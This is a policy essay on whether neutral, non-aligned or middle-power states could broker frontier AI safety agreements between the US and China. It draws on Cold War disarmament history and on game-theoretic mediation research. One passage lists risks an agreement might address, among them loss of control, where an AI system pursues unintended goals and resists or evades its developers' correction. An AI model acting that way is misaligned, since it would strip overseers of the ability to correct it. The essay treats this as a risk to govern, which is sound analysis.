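# Could neutral and non-aligned states broker frontier AI safety agreements?

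## Neutral states, non-aligned states and frontier AI: the background

During the Cold War, states outside the American and Soviet alliances regularly took part in nuclear diplomacy. They proposed rules, hosted talks, drafted compromise texts and offered to serve as inspectors. They also bargained over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which allows five states to hold nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Today the United States and China lead the world in AI, and no treaty between them limits what either may build. Some writers on arms control are again looking to third parties. In *A World Rearmed*, a June 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mely Caballero-Anthony named AI among the fields that existing treaties do not properly cover. Caballero-Anthony called for middle powers and regional coalitions to lead on arms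 control, arguing that the great powers show no interest in it.

Whether such states could broker an agreement on AI depends partly on which states are meant. People discussing this question often use "neutral", "non-aligned" and "middle power" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things.

### Neutral, non-aligned and middle power

A neutral state stays out of military alliances as a matter of law or settled policy. *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* (Lottaz and Iwama, 2024) describes how the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 treated neutrality more narrowly, as the legal position of any state at peace while others fought. That neutrality ended with the war, though Switzerland was an exception, having practised permanent neutrality since 1815. This older meaning did not suit the Cold War, which no armistice would end, and by the 1950s being neutral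 mostly meant keeping out of the two alliances in peacetime.

Even among neutrals the practice varied a good deal. Sweden never wrote neutrality into its constitution or its laws. It was a principle of foreign policy, and Swedish governments read it generously: they joined the United Nations in 1946, took part in the Marshall Plan, unofficially followed Western export controls and planned their defences against one enemy only, the Soviet Union. Switzerland took a lawyer's view. Its government concluded in 1945 that UN membership would be very hard to square with constitutional neutrality, and the country stayed out until 2002. It did give the UN the use of the Palais des Nations in Geneva. The Swiss therefore hosted disarmament talks in which they had no seat, while Sweden, whose neutrality was much the softer of the two, sat at the table. (Sweden gave up the policy altogether in 2024, when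 it joined NATO.)

A non-aligned state declined to join either Cold War bloc. The term came from the newly independent countries of Asia and Africa, and Yugoslavia. According to Lottaz and Iwama, they disliked "neutralism" as a European word, and it was also a term of abuse in Washington. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, said in 1956 that neutrality was in most circumstances "immoral and short-sighted". India and Egypt are the standard examples of non-aligned states. They had no legal status to protect and were willing to speak about other countries' disputes. In July 1956 Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt met Yugoslavia's Josip Broz Tito on the island of Brioni. In a joint statement, they condemned the division of the world into blocs and called for nuclear and conventional disarmament under adequate supervision, chiefly through the United Nations. The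 Non-Aligned Movement was founded at Belgrade five years later, largely on Tito's initiative, according to NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*.

Switzerland had promised in advance to take no side in a war, while non-aligned states such as India and Egypt had made no such promise and judged each question as it came. Egypt bought arms from the Soviet bloc from 1955 and considered this compatible with non-alignment. Non-aligned states did not object to all alliances either. The Bandung Conference of 1955, where Asian and African governments first met on their own, accepted collective self-defence and rejected only arrangements that served the interests of the big powers.

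A "middle power" is a state with some diplomatic or economic weight that is not a great power. The term describes a state's size and leaves open whose side it is on. Canada, the clearest case, was a founding member of NATO and took part in the disarmament talks of the 1960s as one of the five Western delegations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) urges middle powers to preserve their freedom of choice between the United States and China, but it mainly concerns European countries, Japan and South Korea, most of which are American allies. The case for their independence in AI may be a good one, but it does not show that they would be impartial.

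### The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee

Eight non-aligned states took part in nuclear diplomacy as members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which met in Geneva from 1962 to 1969. Its predecessor, with five members from each of the two blocs, had stopped meeting in 1960. When the Soviet Union suggested a wider membership, the American government agreed but worried about which states would join. In *Circular telegram 2042 to certain diplomatic missions, June 17*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk (1961) told American embassies that he wanted to add ten members: India, Japan, Pakistan, Tunisia, the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time), Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and Sweden. He based the list on geography because he feared that choosing states for their neutrality alone would suggest a group "acting en bloc as arbiter between East and West".

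The two powers negotiated over the membership for six months, and the General Assembly, at India's prompting, urged them to settle it. Earlier in the same session, according to United Nations minutes, Iraq's delegate had granted that the world's future lay mainly in the hands of two great powers but said it should not be left to them alone. On 13 December 1961 the American and Soviet delegates brought a joint text to the Assembly's committee on disarmament, which adopted it by acclamation at the same sitting. The minutes, the United Nations' *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961), show that delegates understood the text differently. Adlai Stevenson, for the United States, said that the new members represented a fair geographical spread, while Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, said that they belonged to no military blocs. Nigeria's delegate hoped to be an "impartial observer" who would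 keep the two camps from clashing.

Six names from Rusk's list survived. Japan and Pakistan, both American allies, dropped out along with Tunisia and Argentina, and Burma and Ethiopia came in. The full membership was:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western | United States, United Kingdom, France, Canada, Italy |
| Eastern | Soviet Union, Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia |
| Non-aligned | Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden, United Arab Republic |

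"Non-aligned" is a loose label for the states in the last row. Sweden was a European neutral. Brazil, Mexico and Sweden never became full members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Brazil and Mexico had signed the 1947 Rio treaty, a mutual defence pact with the United States. Canada's delegate described the eight most accurately that evening, as states outside NATO and the Warsaw Treaty. They also did not speak as a formal group. Lottaz and Iwama note that the eight submitted joint papers in the names of their separate countries.

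Only Argentina's delegate complained at the meeting, saying that Argentina had never asked for a seat and resented having its name circulated and then removed. As the complaint illustrates, the non-aligned members owed their seats to an agreement between the two powers whose dispute they hoped to ease.

The committee's procedure also came from the United States and the Soviet Union. The committee opened on 14 March 1962 at the Palais des Nations with seventeen delegations, because France stayed away. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the First Meeting* (1962) covers a fifteen-minute private session in which the members adopted a joint American and Soviet paper on procedure almost unchanged. The chair would pass to a different country every day, in alphabetical order. The United States and the Soviet Union became permanent co-chairmen, and each day's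 incoming chairman would normally consult them about the next day's business. V. K. Krishna Menon, for India, would have been content to leave the chairmanship entirely to the two powers. The United Arab Republic's foreign minister leaned towards a similar view and found the proposed arrangement "lacking in some ways", but did not oppose it.

Although their formal role was only to consult, the co-chairmen ran the agenda in practice, as their first report makes fairly plain. In *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference*, Zorin and Dean (1962) recount that they agreed a plan of work, which the committee then endorsed, and wrote the working draft of a disarmament treaty's preamble. Talks on a nuclear test ban went to a subcommittee of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. None of the eight had a seat on it, although they addressed a joint memorandum to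 its three members in April.

India saw a modest role for the eight. Jain (1962), in *India and Nuclear Disarmament*, an internal paper by a research officer in the Indian foreign ministry, held that only the two principal powers could settle the matter and that India could do no more than help to bring them together. India had suggested the committee's informal meetings and the test-ban subcommittee, on which it did not sit. When a debate on war propaganda turned bitter, India had proposed moving to other subjects and so, by Jain's account, averted a deadlock. Jain was writing to a superior and had reason to favour the department, so some of this credit may be inflated. Still, the paper gives a believable picture of influence that was small, procedural and dependent on both sides wanting to continue.

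### Frontier AI and what an agreement might cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising case law and planning a chemistry experiment, unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays. Newer models soon surpass the leading ones, so the models that count as frontier AI keep changing. Developers train these models with large amounts of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

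Private companies do most frontier AI development, and they are concentrated in the United States and China. According to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings and drawn from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight. These counts if anything understate the concentration, because "notable" is a wider category than "frontier" and the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Private AI investment was even more lopsided in 2025, at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed investment.

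Three dangers come up most often as subjects for an agreement. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and resists or evades their attempts to correct it. Developers cannot rule this out with certainty by inspecting the system. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, stresses that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it produced a given output. The effects of such a failure could cross borders, so each government has some interest in how careful the other is.

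Misuse is a more familiar worry. A terrorist group or criminal gang might use a capable model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Open-weight release makes misuse harder to prevent, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

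A company or government that believes a rival is close behind in the AI race has a reason to shorten testing and release early. The rival has the same reason, so both may take risks that neither would have taken alone. Tran describes how firms put speed and scale ahead of making their systems intelligible, and argues that geopolitical rivalry entrenches this habit. An agreement could help if it let each side slow down without fearing that the other would not.

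A third party might try to broker four types of agreement, listed here roughly in order of how much they require of the parties.

| Type | What the parties would promise | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | To observe a stated principle, such as human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought |
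| Incident notices | To warn one another when a system escapes its operators' control or thieves take a dangerous model | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Limits on the spread of capability | To keep dangerous models from others, by guarding weights, restricting open-weight release or controlling chip sales | The NPT |
| Limits on development | To stay under a ceiling, for instance on the compute that goes into training one model, or to pause | The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |

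Governments can announce a norm without any means of checking it, but a ceiling on development would need verification. A state that cheated in secret might gain a great deal, so its rival would want proof of compliance before accepting the limit. In the RSIS commentary, Caballero-Anthony advises starting with the easier steps of open channels and confidence-building, and leaving treaty-writing for later. That is sensible, though notices and declarations would do little about the AI race.

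### The candidates and the work

Several states are mentioned as possible brokers. Switzerland is still legally neutral and still has Geneva as a diplomatic venue. Singapore belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement and has working relations with both the United States and China. India and Brazil sat on the ENDC and are much more influential now than they were then. The Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, are members of the Non-Aligned Movement with money to spend on data centres. All of these states depend to some degree on American or Chinese technology.

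Tran proposes a category of "technological swing states", middle powers with both technical ability and room for manoeuvre, and takes Singapore, India and South Korea as cases. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, so the category includes states that are neither neutral nor non-aligned. That may be necessary, because alignment in AI no longer follows military alliances alone. Brookings describes two rival groupings: Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both. Reuters reported in August that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department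 will send it. If that became the rule, a state could become aligned by joining a supply-chain agreement, even if it belonged to no military pact.

A broker is a third party that helps rivals reach or keep an agreement. It can propose a rule before the great powers want it, as Ireland did with the spread of nuclear weapons from 1958. It can host the talks, or bring the rivals' scientists together while their governments are not speaking. It can draft a text that neither side would accept from the other. A group of states can also conclude its own treaty first and invite the great powers to respect it, as Latin American governments did at Tlatelolco in 1967. States whose signatures the great powers need can hold out for something in return. Once an agreement exists, an outsider can help verify that the parties are keeping it. A state that can offer a city and discretion can host talks, but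 it may lack the trained staff needed for inspections, or permission to enter places that a government or company would rather keep closed.

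## What a third party can add to a negotiation between rivals

India's foreign ministry concluded in 1962 that India could do little more than bring the two great powers together. Scholars of mediation consider this the most modest role a third party can play. *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) draws on eight case studies, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966 and Algeria's mediation between the United States and Iran over the American hostages in 1980–81. It defines mediation as intervention by an outsider that the adversaries accept, that uses no force and that does not aim to help one of them win. A mediator can only persuade, unlike an arbitrator, whose verdict the parties have promised in advance to obey. Brokering is broader than mediation because it also includes inspections and bargaining over the third party's own signature, but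 much of the theory still applies.

### Messages, proposals and leverage

Rivals are sometimes afraid to contact each other, or fear that making a concession directly will look weak. A mediator can then act as what Zartman and Touval call a "telephone wire". It can also propose deals, because bad relations may keep the parties from thinking of one that would suit both. In the Rhodesian talks of 1979, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, proposed a settlement that combined the white government's demand for a constitution with the nationalists' demand for a free election. Finally, a mediator can use its own resources to push the parties towards an agreement.

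Such pushing requires leverage, which Zartman and Touval trace to three sources: the parties' need for a way out, the mediator's ability to shift its support from one side to the other, and the aid or other rewards it can offer or withhold. In the cases they studied, the parties' need mattered most. A mediator could increase that need but could not create it. Mediators also tended to want success more than the parties did, which reduced their leverage. A small neutral state's support adds little to either side, and it has little to offer a superpower, so almost all of its leverage has to come from the rivals' need for a way out.

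Rivals may accept a mediator that is not impartial. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation although the Soviet Union was close to India, partly because Moscow might use that closeness to bring India to an agreement. The United States accepted Algeria because Algerians could reach people around Ayatollah Khomeini. Zartman and Touval conclude that parties choose a mediator for the outcome it can produce. However, they studied mainly successful mediations, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how often well-connected mediators fail.

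Princen (1992), in *Intermediaries in International Conflict*, distinguishes "neutral" mediators, which are weak and impartial, from "principals", which are powerful and have their own interests in the dispute. Switzerland would usually be a neutral and the United States a principal. Princen found that mediators with bargaining power are not always the most effective. One plausible reason, from Zartman and Touval's account, is that each party tries to draw a powerful mediator into a coalition against the other, so the mediator becomes one more player to bargain with.

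### When to believe a warning

Mediators often tell one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asked when the listener should believe them. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falklands. The warning was true, and Galtieri dismissed it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade as Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the warning whether or not it was true. Russia leaned towards Serbia and had no motive to frighten it into an unnecessary concession. (Other scholars doubt that the threat of invasion decided the matter.)

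Kydd modeled this idea as a game. One side, A, makes an offer to the other, B, without knowing how much B would suffer from a fight. A mediator with some evidence about B advises A before A makes the offer. The "fight" can be any harmful result of failed talks, which for AI might be an unrestrained race.

An example with small numbers shows how the game works. The costs come from Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, and A's chance of winning comes from Kydd. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, A has a 40 per cent chance of taking everything, and fighting costs it 10, so A expects 30 from a fight. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting costs B either 10, in which case B is resolute and expects 50 from a fight, or 50, in which case B is bluffing and expects only 10. A thinks the two equally likely. A's payoffs are then:

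| | A offers B 50 | A offers B 10 |
|---|---|---|
| B is resolute | Deal: A keeps 50 | Fight: A expects 30 |
| B is bluffing | Deal: A keeps 50 | Deal: A keeps 90 |

Without advice, A can take a certain 50 or offer 10, which gives it an even chance of getting 90 or 30, an average of 60. It therefore offers 10, with a 50 per cent risk of a fight.

A mediator now joins, with evidence about B that is right 70 per cent of the time. If A believes a warning that B is resolute, the low offer of 10 is worth only 48 to A on average, so A offers 50 and there is no fight. If A believes a report that B is bluffing, it offers 10 and runs a 30 per cent risk of a fight. If the mediator is honest and A believes it, the overall risk of a fight falls from 50 per cent to 15 per cent.

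A mediator that wants only peace cannot deliver this improvement. When its evidence suggests that B is bluffing, an honest report leaves a 30 per cent risk of a fight, while a false warning leaves none. The mediator therefore always warns A. A understands this and ignores the warning, so the risk goes back to 50 per cent.

A mediator with some sympathy for A can do better. Suppose it values each point A gets at *w* points of its own and loses 10 points if there is a fight. When its evidence suggests B is bluffing, it gets an average of 75*w* − 3 from honesty and 50*w* from a false warning, so it will be honest if *w* is above 0.12. When its evidence suggests B is resolute, it gets 50*w* from honesty and 55*w* − 7 from false reassurance, so it will be honest if *w* is below 1.4. A should therefore believe a mediator whose *w* is between 0.12 and 1.4. A mediator with a lower *w* would give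 false warnings because it cares too much about peace, and one with a higher *w* would give false reassurance because it wants A to win more than A does.

So only a mediator that is a government's friend can talk it into a concession. The government's adversary may welcome such a mediator for that reason. Kydd cites Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers did worse when they were allies of the mediator. Good mediators are scarce, though, because they must also know something about the other side, and people who know the other side well often come to share its views. Haig understood British intentions through his long association with British officials, but the Argentines discounted what he said because of that association. For AI, the state best placed to persuade Washington that Beijing will walk out would be one that Washington considers a friend and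 that has its own sources in Beijing. Few states fit that description, and perhaps no neutral ones do.

### Vouching for a rival's good faith

Two governments may both want an agreement but fear that the other will sign it and cheat. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005 working paper; published version 2006) examined whether a mediator can ease that fear. In its model, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and gets 0 if both defect. A player that cooperates while the other defects suffers a loss. Kydd calls a player trustworthy if it would gain no more by exploiting the other's cooperation than by returning it.

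Even a trustworthy player may defect out of fear. If it would gain 0.5 by cheating and lose 2 if the other cheated, it will cooperate only when it thinks the other is at least 80 per cent likely to cooperate. A mediator who knows something about both players' past conduct could provide that confidence by privately telling each whether the other is trustworthy.

Here too, a mediator that wants only cooperation fails, because it will vouch for both players whatever it knows. Bias, which helped in the earlier game, also causes failure here. A mediator that favours A does not mind if A exploits B, so it will urge B to trust A regardless. It could be honest with A about B, but the agreement needs both players' trust. To be credible to both in a single round, a mediator must prefer no deal to one in which either side exploits the other, which Kydd calls being "exploitation averse". Such a mediator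 wants a moderate outcome and does not fear conflict so much that it would say anything to prevent it.

The two results differ partly because the games allow for different kinds of mediator. The 2003 game includes only mediators that share one side's preferences or are indifferent to the terms. The later one allows for a mediator whose preferred outcome lies between those of the two sides, which gives it a reason to protect each of them.

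A mediator's concern for its reputation can partly make up for not having the right preferences. Even a mediator that is moderately biased, or that wants only peace, may find honesty worthwhile if nobody would hire it again after it vouched for a party that cheated. Kydd suggests that Scandinavian diplomats could have this incentive because their countries specialise in resolving conflicts. President Clinton had the opposite incentive at Camp David in 2000, because he had a great deal to gain from a settlement and little prospect of another such chance.

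This later result is more encouraging for neutral and non-aligned states. A country that would suffer if either the United States or China secured a commanding lead in AI has a selfish reason to report cheating by either of them. Both powers have grounds to discount assurances from a government that can point only to its desire for peace.

### What a go-between can know

In both of Kydd's games the mediator has its own evidence from the start. Fey and Ramsay studied a mediator that knows only what the rivals tell it. In the example above, a bluffing B would get 50 instead of 10 if the mediator told A that B was resolute, so B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. If A would never believe the mediator, B can safely be candid with it, but doing so achieves nothing. Fey and Ramsay proved that when what each side hides is how willing it is to bear the losses from a fight, a mediator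 without independent information can achieve nothing that direct talks could not. The result holds for a wide class of bargaining games, whatever the mediator's preferences.

The proof covers only mediators that carry messages and make recommendations but cannot change what the parties stand to gain or lose. It also takes the list of possible deals as given, so it does not cover a mediator that invents a new one. And it applies to rivals who are unsure of each other's resolve. Fey and Ramsay note that Horner, Morelli and Squintani reached different results for rivals who are unsure which of them would win. The United States and China are probably unsure both how much the other wants to race and how far ahead it is, so the proof covers only part of their problem.

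The evidence that Fey and Ramsay collected mostly supports their argument. In a 2008 study by Savun, mediation had a predicted 1.4 per cent chance of success when the mediator had no independent information and a 39.7 per cent chance when it had a great deal. But Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the disputants, which also bring leverage, and this may explain part of the difference. The figures also compare mediators with one another, not with direct talks.

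In a laboratory experiment, Wilkenfeld and colleagues had 212 undergraduates negotiate a simulated border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one that could only relay messages and act as a sounding board, and some had one that could also reward and punish. Only mediators who could reward and punish raised the players' payoffs and affected how long the crisis lasted. Yet pairs with either kind of mediator reached agreement more often than pairs with none, which fits the theory poorly. Students in a simulation are a weak guide to governments, but the result is a reason not to dismiss mediators who cannot reward or punish entirely.

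Tran argues that middle powers can certify AI systems where the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims, because authority passes to whoever runs trusted institutions for auditing and certification. Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that a certifier must also gather its own information, since it adds little by repeating what a government or company has told it. Gathering that information requires entering places that hold commercial and military secrets.

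### The record of biased and neutral mediators

Statistical studies of real conflicts do not settle whether a mediator's bias helps. Bercovitch and Houston's 1993 study of 364 mediation efforts, cited by Kydd, found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to succeed more often. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson 2009) argues that neutral mediators hurry towards an agreement at the expense of its quality, while biased ones take care to secure guarantees for their own side. *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber 2012) considers biased mediation relatively ineffective, though it offers qualitative evidence for this. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga 2024) finds that it helps to have several mediators, with some leaning towards each side.

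Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. In Kydd's 2003 paper, an "unbiased" mediator does not care what the terms are. Rauchhaus, who found that neutral mediators can be credible, counted a mediator as neutral if its preferred terms lay between the two sides' proposals. Scholars using different definitions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about neutrality without contradicting each other.

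A harder problem is that mediators are not assigned to disputes at random. If rivals call for help only after their own efforts have failed, mediators get the worst cases and will look less useful than they are. Svensson found that the parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most damaging conflicts, though this was not true of disputes between states. Mediators also choose which disputes to enter, and according to Beber, those most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step forward. A simple comparison of success rates therefore mixes the mediator's skill with the difficulty of the case, and statisticians can only partly separate the two.

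Most of these data also come from wars and armed crises. Arms control negotiations are much rarer and often take place in peacetime, when no battlefield stalemate pushes the parties to settle. The statistics are therefore more useful for suggesting questions about particular cases than for estimating the odds of an AI agreement.

### Five conditions for a useful broker

Taken together, the theory and the evidence suggest five conditions that should hold if a broker is to make a difference.

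1. **Both rivals prefer some agreement to none.** A broker can make them feel the need more sharply but cannot supply it. If Washington or Beijing expects to do better by racing than under any ceiling it could obtain, no outsider will produce a ceiling, though one might still help with a smaller matter such as incident notices.
2. **The obstacle is one that an outsider can remove.** Outsiders can help when the rivals lack contact, fear losing face, cannot find a workable text or doubt each other's compliance. They can do little about a parliament that will not ratify or two aims that cannot both be met.
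3. **The broker holds something the rivals need.** It may be a text, a meeting place, trained inspectors, independent information or a signature without which the agreement would be worth less.
4. **Both rivals believe the broker.** How much belief they need depends on the work. Negotiators can judge a draft by reading it, whatever they think of its author, but they have to take an inspector's report largely on trust.
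5. **Direct talks would not do as well.** Fey and Ramsay's theorem is a reason to be sceptical of any broker that only carries messages. The rivals may also have substitutes at home. *Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes* (1991), which draws on US–Soviet cases, points out that a member of one of the adversaries can supply the services of a mediator.

A negotiation can meet all five and still collapse because a government changes or a war begins.

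### Asking what would have happened without the broker

The hardest condition to check is whether direct talks would have done as well, because nobody can rerun the negotiation without the broker. Algeria, for example, was the principal mediator of the January 1981 hostage agreement between the United States and Iran, and earlier attempts to negotiate the hostages' release had failed. But the Shah had died by the time serious talks opened in September 1980, and during the talks the war with Iraq and the coming change of US president put growing pressure on both sides. According to Zartman and Touval, the hostages had also served their purpose in Iran's domestic politics. Iran therefore had good reasons to settle, whoever mediated. Algeria's work may well have helped the two governments reach terms, but it does not account for their readiness to settle.

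A historian can begin to judge whether a broker made a difference by establishing the rivals' positions just before the broker acted and what was keeping them apart. If the positions then moved, the historian can look for evidence that the broker moved them. A rival's internal papers discussing the broker's draft are stronger evidence than the broker's own memoirs, since mediators like to claim credit. The historian can also look for other causes, such as a crisis, a new leader or better satellite surveillance, and for someone else who would have done the same job without the broker. A comparison is especially useful if the same two rivals settled a similar question on their own at about the same time.

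A broker's effect on an agreement will usually be a matter of degree. Without the broker, the rivals might have reached no agreement, a later one, one on different terms, or much the same one at the same time. Historians can seldom prove that there would have been no agreement. But bringing an agreement forward by a year would still be valuable, particularly with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

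## Proposing a rule early: Ireland's nuclear resolutions and AI at the United Nations

Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is the usual example of an outsider proposing a rule before the great powers wanted one. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, raised the subject at the United Nations in September 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty, and in July 1968 Aiken went to Moscow to be the first to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Many Irish and American diplomatic papers from those years are now open and show who resisted the proposal, who changed its wording and why.

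### An exchange of promises

According to Hautecouverture (2007), in *Non prolifération et désarmement*, the Soviet Union kept Ireland out of the UN for ten years because it was a Western candidate. Ireland entered in December 1955, in a package of sixteen states that preserved the balance between the blocs. Aiken took office in 1957 and began by proposing that both sides pull their troops back in central Europe, which annoyed Washington. He chose the narrower subject of the spread of nuclear weapons because general disarmament was making no progress.

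Frank Aiken, Ireland's Minister of External Affairs, argued in a speech on 17 October 1958 that the danger would grow much faster than the number of nuclear states (*Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, 1958). The existing nuclear powers had large cities and a great deal to lose, but as the weapons became simpler and cheaper, he said, they would pass to states with less to lose and eventually to revolutionary groups. One old bomb used in a local quarrel could then start a general war.

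Aiken tabled a draft resolution that would have set up a commission to study the problem and report within a year. His more important idea was in the amendments he proposed to an American-led resolution on nuclear testing. Under these, the states negotiating a test ban would not supply nuclear weapons to anyone else during the talks and any resulting suspension of tests, and states without the weapons would not start making them in the meantime. Each group would give up something specific and have a reason to care whether the other kept its word.

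Aiken expected four objections: the rule would divide the world into nuclear "haves" and "have nots", it might weaken alliances, a ban on testing might make it unnecessary, and nobody could check that states were obeying it. He thought the first three weak but conceded that the fourth had substance, since there was probably no sure way to detect a secret delivery of warheads. But he argued that a nuclear power would have little to gain from secretly arming an ally, because it would be giving away part of its own power and the world would find out as soon as the ally used the weapon. This is a good argument about suppliers, but it doesn't address a state that secretly builds its own bomb.

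### Four years of votes

The American government had both public and private objections to the Irish proposal. In a telegram on 24 October 1958, the US State Department (1958) told the delegation in New York to say that the United States shared Ireland's aim but could not accept an obligation that nobody could verify, and that any such limit belonged in a wider disarmament agreement. The department added a further reason that "cannot of course be used publicly". NATO's leaders had decided in December 1957 to store American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in wartime. The United States would keep custody of the warheads, so it did not consider this to be spreading nuclear weapons, but the Irish proposal would invite others to say that it was.

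Still, that November Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, acknowledged that Aiken's idea had "great appeal" and that the United States and its allies would struggle to oppose it in public (O'Driscoll 2025, *‘A real bell ringer in international politics’*).

Aiken saw that the draft would not pass. On 31 October he asked the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to vote on one paragraph, a statement that more nuclear states would increase tension and make disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted in favour and most Western states abstained, including Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Norway, which Hautecouverture says had given the Irish unofficial support. Aiken then withdrew the rest of the draft.

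The following May, an opposition question in the Irish parliament made him explain himself. He gave four reasons, recorded in the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959). He said the vote had already secured the principle, as the committee's rapporteur had also told the Assembly in the UN General Assembly's *779th Plenary Meeting* (1958). He argued that it would have been wrong to divide members over mere machinery, and that a new Disarmament Commission could take up the details. Finally, he said many governments had not had time to study the text and might have voted against it, "compromising the prospects of final agreement". The last reason is the shrewdest, because a government that has abstained can support next year's version without reversing itself.

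Aiken returned each autumn with a stronger text:

| Year | What the Irish text did | Result | Main abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Recognised the danger | 37–0–44, in committee | Most Western states |
| 1959 (resolution 1380) | Asked a ten-nation committee to study a possible agreement | 68–0–12 | Soviet bloc, France |
| 1960 (resolution 1576) | Called for a permanent agreement, and for voluntary restraint until then | 68–0–26 | United States, France, other NATO states |
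| 1961 (resolution 1665) | Called on states to conclude an agreement | Adopted by acclamation | No vote taken |

The American vote in 1959 marked a smaller change of position than it appears to. *Irish Disarmament Resolution* (1959), a telegram from the US Mission to the United Nations, records Lodge telling Aiken that the United States would support the text as a referral to the ten-nation committee, which was about to begin work in Geneva. The Soviet bloc now objected. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959), Bulgaria's delegate pointed out that the draft would let a nuclear power put its weapons on an ally's territory as long as it kept control of them. Vasily Kuznetsov, for the Soviet Union, said that Ireland was tacitly approving NATO's deployments. France, which was close to testing its first bomb, would not endorse a nuclear monopoly for states that remained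 free to continue the arms race.

In 1960 Ireland found four co-sponsors, Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco, and asked for actual restraint. The United States abstained, and Douglas Dillon, the Under Secretary of State, sent instructions to get as many NATO members as possible to abstain too. Over these three years, the American and Soviet votes depended much more on how the text affected their own interests than on Irish persuasion. Washington would vote for a study but not for restraint. Moscow favoured the proposal when it embarrassed NATO and stopped favouring it when the wording protected NATO's arrangements.

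The campaign also drew criticism at home. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* describes opposition politicians complaining that a tiny country with no nuclear industry was making enemies over matters that belonged to the great powers. Prime Minister Seán Lemass had to defend Aiken in parliament in July 1959, and in January 1961 his own deputy circulated a critique of the whole scheme.

### The word "control"

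The Kennedy administration, which took office in January 1961, was willing to support an Irish text if the wording could be settled. *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin* (Ronan, 1961), an internal account by one of the Irish delegates, describes how it was settled. Ireland's first draft that year would have had the nuclear powers promise "not to give" nuclear weapons to other states, and the other states promise "not to accept or to make" them. Irish officials showed the draft in advance to the American, British, French, Canadian, Japanese, Polish and Soviet governments.

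Britain objected at once that "not to give" was incompatible with NATO's plans. The US State Department replied that it could support the draft if those words became "not to relinquish control over" and if Britain and France supported it too. That change addressed only the nuclear powers' promise, not the one made by non-nuclear states. At a NATO Council meeting on 11 October, reported in a telegram to the US State Department (1961), Belgium's ambassador complained that non-nuclear allies would be promising not to accept weapons that the alliance meant to store with them. Dirk Stikker, NATO's Secretary General, agreed.

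The Americans suggested that the allies vote for the Irish text and record privately, within NATO, that it did not affect the stockpiles or any future joint nuclear force. The American mission in New York had already warned the US State Department (1961) that stating this interpretation publicly at the UN might bring charges of a "disingenuous attempt to mislead world". According to another telegram to the US State Department (1961), the Dutch ambassador scornfully told the Council on 25 October that it could accept the text with a mental reservation or have the courage to propose an amendment. Nearly all the allies were ready to accept a British amendment that inserted "control of" after "accept".

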